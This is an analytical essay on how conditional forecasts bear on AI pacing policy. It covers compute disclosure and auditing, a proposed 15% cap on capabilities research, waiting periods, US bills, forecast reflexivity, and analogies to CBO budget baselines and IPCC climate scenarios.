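The invented example uses worldwide chip sales because outsiders can estimate them. A company's experiment compute would be a better guide to its research, but only the company knows how much it uses. The table draws on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) and on the list of missing data in Cunningham and colleagues.

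| Input | What outsiders can estimate now | What only companies can report |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip sales, data centres and a rough split between uses | Exact shares for training, experiments, AI workers and customers |
| Training runs | Approximate figures for some models | Training compute of every leading model |
| Labour | Number of researchers | How researchers spend their time, and what share of technical advances AI produces |
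| Capital | Capital spending and revenue of listed companies | How R&D budgets divide between people, data, experiments and AI workers |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Trends in published models | Its growth inside the company |

Training compute might be the easiest gap to close. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies already know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the figures immediately. Anthropic has begun to release some internal data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

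Figures that companies publish voluntarily are an unreliable basis for a condition that has to last until 2029, because a company can stop publishing them at any time. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry. These totals would be enough for many forecasts, since a condition on the industry's experiment compute can be scored without knowing each company's share.

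Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how they use their compute and independent auditors to check the reports. In Larsen and Dean's version, each company would keep a database of every computing job, with its purpose and the chip-hours it used. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. An error of 6% of a company's total compute would hardly matter for a condition about that total, but it could matter for a condition about how much goes to capabilities research. A company that reported using 20% of its compute for that research might really be using 26%, nearly a third more.

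Companies would have much more reason to cheat if governments used the reports to enforce a cap. Lifland warns that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. Companies would probably be more honest, but less likely to be audited, if they published the data only for information.

Auditors also need to know what to count. In early 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found no standard method, and the only public guidelines came from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute a project uses, which would include failed attempts as well as the final training run.

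Dividing compute between capabilities research and everything else is harder still. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, deliberately count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because they want to slow that research down and companies would try to relabel it. For a forecaster this overstates the input, but it does little harm if the overstatement stays constant, since a condition on growth depends only on the change from year to year. But if companies moved chips from clear cases to doubtful ones, the reported figure could stay the same while the compute that actually improves their models fell. A condition on capabilities compute therefore has to specify the definition as well as the data source, and that definition has to stay fixed even if the auditors later adopt a better one.

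## What does a conditional forecast change for policy?

A government deciding whether to limit or fund a research input needs to compare conditional forecasts to estimate how much difference the input would make. To prepare for AI, it can use the overall probability that the technology will arrive, whatever the cause.

Suppose a labour ministry could spend $10 billion on a retraining programme that would save $25 billion if AGI arrives before 2033 and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth paying for if the chance of AGI by then is above 40%, so with the invented forecast of 47%, the ministry should go ahead. Whether the 47% comes from cheap chips or clever researchers doesn't affect this decision.

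Suppose a technology ministry is considering a limit on chip sales. In the same example, an imposed stall in sales lowered the chance of AGI from 48% to 35%. The ministry needs that 13-point difference, along with estimates of what the limit would cost and how much good a later arrival would do. The 47% doesn't help, because a forecaster could give that figure whether they thought the limit would change the chance by one point or by forty.

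A conditional forecast can help funders choose a budget. ERDA's fusion plan forecast a demonstration reactor in 2005 if Congress funded Logic II, and in 1998 if it funded Logic III. A single date averaged over all the budgets Congress might approve could have helped an electricity company plan its power stations, but it would have been almost useless to the committee that set the budget. To calculate that date, the planners would also have had to guess what the committee was about to decide.

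### A cap on capabilities research

The clearest current example is the 15% cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean proposed for the AI Futures Project. They roughly estimate that the cap would cause a one-year delay if it started in January 2027. It is one of several 2026 proposals to "pace" AI, meaning to delay the development of AI systems at a given level of capability. The cap would cover experiments, data generation, training more capable models, and the AI workers that help with any of these. Larsen and Dean doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

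The AI Futures Project usually estimates such delays by running its model with and without the policy. In August, its *How to pace the US frontier* did this for a stricter rule, using Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median settings as the baselines. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The simulation assumed that the rule would start only when the Automated Coder arrived, and that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would.

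A much simpler calculation shows how a cap could cause a delay of about a year. The company in Larsen and Dean's illustration starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so a 15% cap cuts its research compute by a factor of about 4.3. Because the cap limits only the share, research compute can still grow as the company's total compute grows. If the total triples every year, research compute returns to its old level after about 16 months.

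Suppose a milestone needs a fixed total of research compute, counting everything the company has used so far, and nothing else matters. The time to reach it under the cap is then

time = ln[1 + c × (g^D − 1)] ÷ ln g

where D is how many years away the milestone would be without the cap, g is the yearly growth in compute, and c is the factor by which the cap cuts research compute. The table uses a g of 3. Its last column is for a company that reports 15% but really uses 21%, the 6-point error that Larsen and Dean think strong auditing would still allow.

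| Time to the milestone without a cap | Delay if the company uses 15% | Delay if it really uses 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 1 year | 12.6 months | 9.4 months |
| 2 years | 14.9 months | 11.3 months |

For a milestone a year away, an honest company is delayed by about a year, the same as the published estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because this calculation ignores labour, which could lengthen or shorten the delay.

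Under Tadepalli's formula for labour and compute, a cap on R&D compute slows software progress to 52% of its usual pace if people do all the research and the cap affects only their experiments. If AI workers do all the research, progress falls to 23%, because they run on the same chips and the cap reduces labour too. The cap would therefore slow progress more as companies automated their research. If labour and compute are complements, human researchers could make up for less of the missing compute. Tadepalli's finding that extra R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration is also an argument for restricting R&D compute.

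Revenue from customers could also shorten the delay. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers will probably earn more, and it could spend the money on more chips. If that raised the growth of its total compute from threefold to fourfold a year, its research compute would recover in less than 13 months instead of 16.

Companies might also cheat. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method of recording and classifying computing jobs isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown without extra auditing. A company could outsource research or label capabilities work as something else. Mislabelling can happen without a deliberate lie, if staff who are short of compute describe their projects in whatever way gets them more. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish their compute shares perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects not classified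 as capabilities research. They want these reports included in financial disclosures or something else that carries real liability for false statements.

A forecast of dates can also miss much of what a policy achieves, because a policy can reduce risk without delaying capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research was at most one percentage point better. These figures depend on an assumption about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which is very hard to know in advance.

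### Which other proposals act on inputs?

According to Larsen and Dean, any proposal that slows AI development must either reduce an input or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. Many of the proposals made in 2026 do neither directly.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out five principles for legislation. Three of them are risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. These give governments information but do not restrict labour, compute or capital, except where the paperwork causes delays. Another is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. This would restrict the quality of AI labour without restricting compute or human staff.

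The modelled effect is small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) puts the median delay at about two months for full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds a delay of about four months to superintelligence. During the wait, researchers keep using the company's previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period, which Gould and Bostock think would cause a 37-day delay.

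Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting period would not provide that much time on these estimates, although he would let a government agency lengthen it substantially. Without conditional forecasts, a reader could easily have assumed that a policy described as a speed limit would provide the extra time its author had asked for.

Lifland also estimated that delaying a training run by six weeks, while research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the run would then use the better algorithms researchers had found in the meantime. Lifland calls this build-up of unused algorithms a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a sudden burst of progress, or that other countries could steal the algorithms.

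The choice between a cap and a waiting period therefore depends partly on when a government wants the extra time. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), posted by elifland and romeo, finds the two about equally good, or the cap slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period come later, so the post recommends both if both are politically feasible. The August proposal had noted that most of the extra time from a constant cap comes while AI is still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety research.

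Another approach is to make companies show outside auditors that each model is safe before they deploy it. If the auditors were not convinced, development would have to stop until the company had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so commercial pressure would probably get weak cases approved. The effect of such a rule is also hard to forecast, because inputs fall only if the auditors reject a safety case. The forecaster therefore has to predict the auditors' decisions as well as the progress of AI.

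Three major proposals were before the US Congress in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

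| Proposal | What it restricts | Does it act on an input? | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap | Compute for capabilities research | Yes | About a year |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Use of the newest model in research | Yes, the quality of AI labour | 2 to 5 months, depending on the milestone |
| Six-week delay to a training run | The timing of training compute | Yes, briefly | 2 to 3 days |
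| Risk assessments, audits and evaluators | Nothing by themselves | No | None published |
| Safety cases | Models that fail the review | Only after a failure | None published |
| FRONTIER Act | Models the government finds dangerous | Only if it blocks their development | None published |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Not directly, though a delayed release earns less | None published |
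| SAFE AI Act | The growth of capabilities | Indirectly, since a company has to slow its research to comply | Depends on the limit |

Unlike the other policies, a limit on capability growth fixes the result and lets the company decide which inputs to cut. Forecasters could predict the limit's effect without knowing the return to research, but the government would need a reliable measure of capability.

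*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, sets out the most ambitious plan, in which the American and Chinese governments use tradable limits on compute to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group gives it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. The 2040 date is therefore a poor basis for preparing for the future, but governments considering such an agreement can still use the ten-year difference when weighing it.

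### The case against slowing down

Much of the opposition to slowing AI progress comes from people who already expect it to be slow and so see no reason to slow it further. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, traces most sincere disagreements about AI policy to different expectations about how fast AI will progress.

Conditional forecasts can narrow this disagreement for some policies. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on using the newest models in research has the most effect if AI is rapidly improving itself. A sceptic who thinks that won't happen should expect the rule to have little effect, and might accept it for that reason. A cap on research compute is harder for the sceptic to accept, because it takes chips away from research even if progress is slow.

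Other opponents accept that progress may be fast but worry about China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. As AI takes over research, that compute also supplies more of the researchers. But Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips when American companies could not, and the cap strengthens this objection. If American companies cut their research compute 4.3-fold and China did not, the American advantage would fall from about ninefold to about twofold. If three equal American companies split that compute, each would have 70% as much as a pooled Chinese project, assuming China devoted 64% of its compute to capabilities research. The cap would be much safer with an agreement that covered China, which Lifland thinks is probably necessary anyway.

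Amodei also thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing but complains that nobody has agreed what it means, so its opponents attack things its supporters don't want.

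Some critics object to the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but does not trust the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Anthropic's interests are a good reason not to let companies choose the baseline against which governments measure a delay. The estimated delays came from people outside the company, so those interests are no reason to think the estimates are wrong.

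The objection most relevant to input forecasts concerns investment. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. It says a pause would frighten investors, leaving only the gradual improvement of chips to drive progress afterwards. This is plausible for a complete halt, since financing is already under strain in late 2026. If it's right, a pause meant to last a year could last much longer, and models that treat investment as fixed would badly underestimate the delay. The argument is weaker against a cap that moves chips to serving paying customers, though investors are also paying for the prospect of better models.

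### When a forecast changes its own inputs

Investors and governments read forecasts and may change the inputs in response. Social scientists call this reflexivity. A forecast of rapid progress could attract the money that makes it come true, or it could alarm a government into imposing a cap.

The AI 2027 scenario had an unusually large audience. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "blew up bigger than expected". Nobody has measured whether it changed spending or laws. Fast AI progress can also provoke resistance without a forecast. *Homeostatic AI Progress* argues that fast progress strains AI companies, forces harder choices about compute on them and turns the public against them, all of which slow progress down.

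Suppose an AI milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by 2032 if inputs keep growing and a 30% chance if they slow. Before anyone publishes a forecast, continued growth is 90% likely, so the overall chance is 66%. Suppose also that a published forecast worries governments, and their reaction lowers the chance of continued growth by five percentage points for every ten points in the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 66%, the chance of continued growth falls to 57% and the chance of the milestone falls to about 53%, so governments' reaction to the forecast has made it too high.

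The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react can, under fairly general conditions, find a prediction that remains correct after publication. Here it is the p that satisfies

p = 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.5p) + 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.5p)

which gives 55%. In practice nobody knows how strongly governments and investors would react to an AI forecast, so the forecaster can't do this calculation with any confidence.

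The conditional forecasts of 70% and 30% are much less vulnerable, because the reaction changes the chance of each path but not the forecast for that path. They would still be wrong if the reaction changed something the condition didn't mention. For example, a government might restrict how companies use AI workers without changing the growth of compute.

### Budgets that assume current law

Congress has long used conditional forecasts to judge bills. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes a ten-year budget baseline that generally assumes current tax and spending laws will not change. If a tax cut is due to expire, the baseline normally includes the expiry, even if everyone expects Congress to renew the cut. The CBO estimates a bill's cost by comparing the budget under the bill with the baseline.

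A baseline can be useful for this purpose and still be a poor prediction. In August 2012, the CBO's baseline projected that the economy would shrink by 0.5% over 2013, because large tax rises and spending cuts were due to begin in January. The office also published an alternative in which Congress cancelled most of the changes and the economy grew by 1.7%. Congress did cancel most of the tax rises, and there was no recession. Anyone who had treated the baseline as a prediction would have prepared for one, but legislators had learned from it what would happen if they did nothing.

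The AI Futures Project's current forecasts can serve as a baseline like the Congressional Budget Office's, since they leave out deliberate slowdowns. But federal law sets most of the rules for the budget office's baseline, and the office uses the same one for every bill, while AI forecasters choose their own. If two groups estimate different delays for the same cap, they may disagree about the cap's effect or may have started from different assumptions about compute.

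### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate scientists have tried publishing a forecast's conditions without their probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, released 40 scenarios for future emissions, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. It declined to say which were more likely. In 2001 the panel projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, a range that came partly from differences between the scenarios and partly from differences between climate models.

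The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that year that policymakers had to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that they would make up their own probabilities if the experts refused to give any. He showed that different ways of combining the scenarios with climate models gave quite different chances of passing the same temperature.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, whereas future emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. In their view, asking experts for probabilities would hide this uncertainty behind false precision.

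The disagreement is easier to settle for a specific decision. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall can't choose the world's emissions, so it needs a probability for each emissions scenario, as Schneider said. Governments negotiating an emissions treaty are choosing between those scenarios, so a probability for each would partly forecast their own behaviour. They mainly need to know how much warming each choice would cause, though each government still has to guess what the others will do.

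Schneider was right that readers would supply the missing probabilities. In 2011 researchers described four new pathways for climate models, again without saying how likely each was. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre by 2100. It assumes no new climate policy and a roughly fivefold increase in coal use. Many scientific papers and news reports came to call it "business as usual", so its results looked like what would happen if governments did nothing more.

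Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that it was becoming less plausible every year. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it that year, pointing out that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of the pathway. This is a fair argument for using RCP8.5 over the next few decades, but a much weaker one for using it for 2100, because the pathways had barely begun to separate by 2020.

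Readers could easily misread an AI forecast in the same way if it assumes that compute will keep growing at recent rates. That assumption sounds like the normal case, but it would require spending trillions of dollars a year by 2030. Giving a probability for each path would make the misreading less likely, though only if people who repeat the forecast include the probability.

### How conditions get lost or misused

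Conditions often disappear when someone shortens a forecast. The title of Gould and Bostock's post gives the effect of a 60-day wait as exactly 126 days, but the text explains that this figure comes from one model of how AI takes off. Larsen and Dean's one-year estimate assumes that the cap starts in January 2027. On the simple calculation above, if the milestone is a year away in January and the cap starts in July, the delay falls from 12.6 months to 9.5. A newspaper that reported in July that "a cap would delay AI by a year" would be quoting an estimate for a January start that was no longer possible.

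The choice of baseline can also determine which side of a policy dispute seems right. In 2025 the CBO estimated that the Senate's version of President Trump's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline that assumed the expiring 2017 tax cuts would continue. Measured against that baseline, the bill reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion, though its effect on the government's actual finances was the same.

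The estimated effect of an AI policy depends on what it is compared with. Suppose Congress is likely to impose a cap in July if it doesn't impose one in January. A January cap would delay the milestone by 12.6 months compared with no cap, but by only about three months compared with a July cap. Supporters would quote the larger figure and opponents the smaller one. Both figures would be correct because they use different baselines, but voters could reasonably conclude that the experts disagreed about AI.

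In a long list of scenarios, almost any policy looks sensible in at least one. A long list also gives a reluctant government an excuse to wait until it is clear which scenario is happening, and there may not be time to wait. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and could push through an AI bill, although the White House may resist. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, more than a year after Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder.

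Governments can make some decisions without first agreeing on how fast AI will progress. For example, they can decide whether to require the audited compute reports that Lifland recommends, which almost every way of slowing AI would need. If AI progresses slowly, the reports will have taken some engineering time and reduced secrecy somewhat. If it progresses quickly, a government will be able to enforce a cap soon after deciding to impose one.
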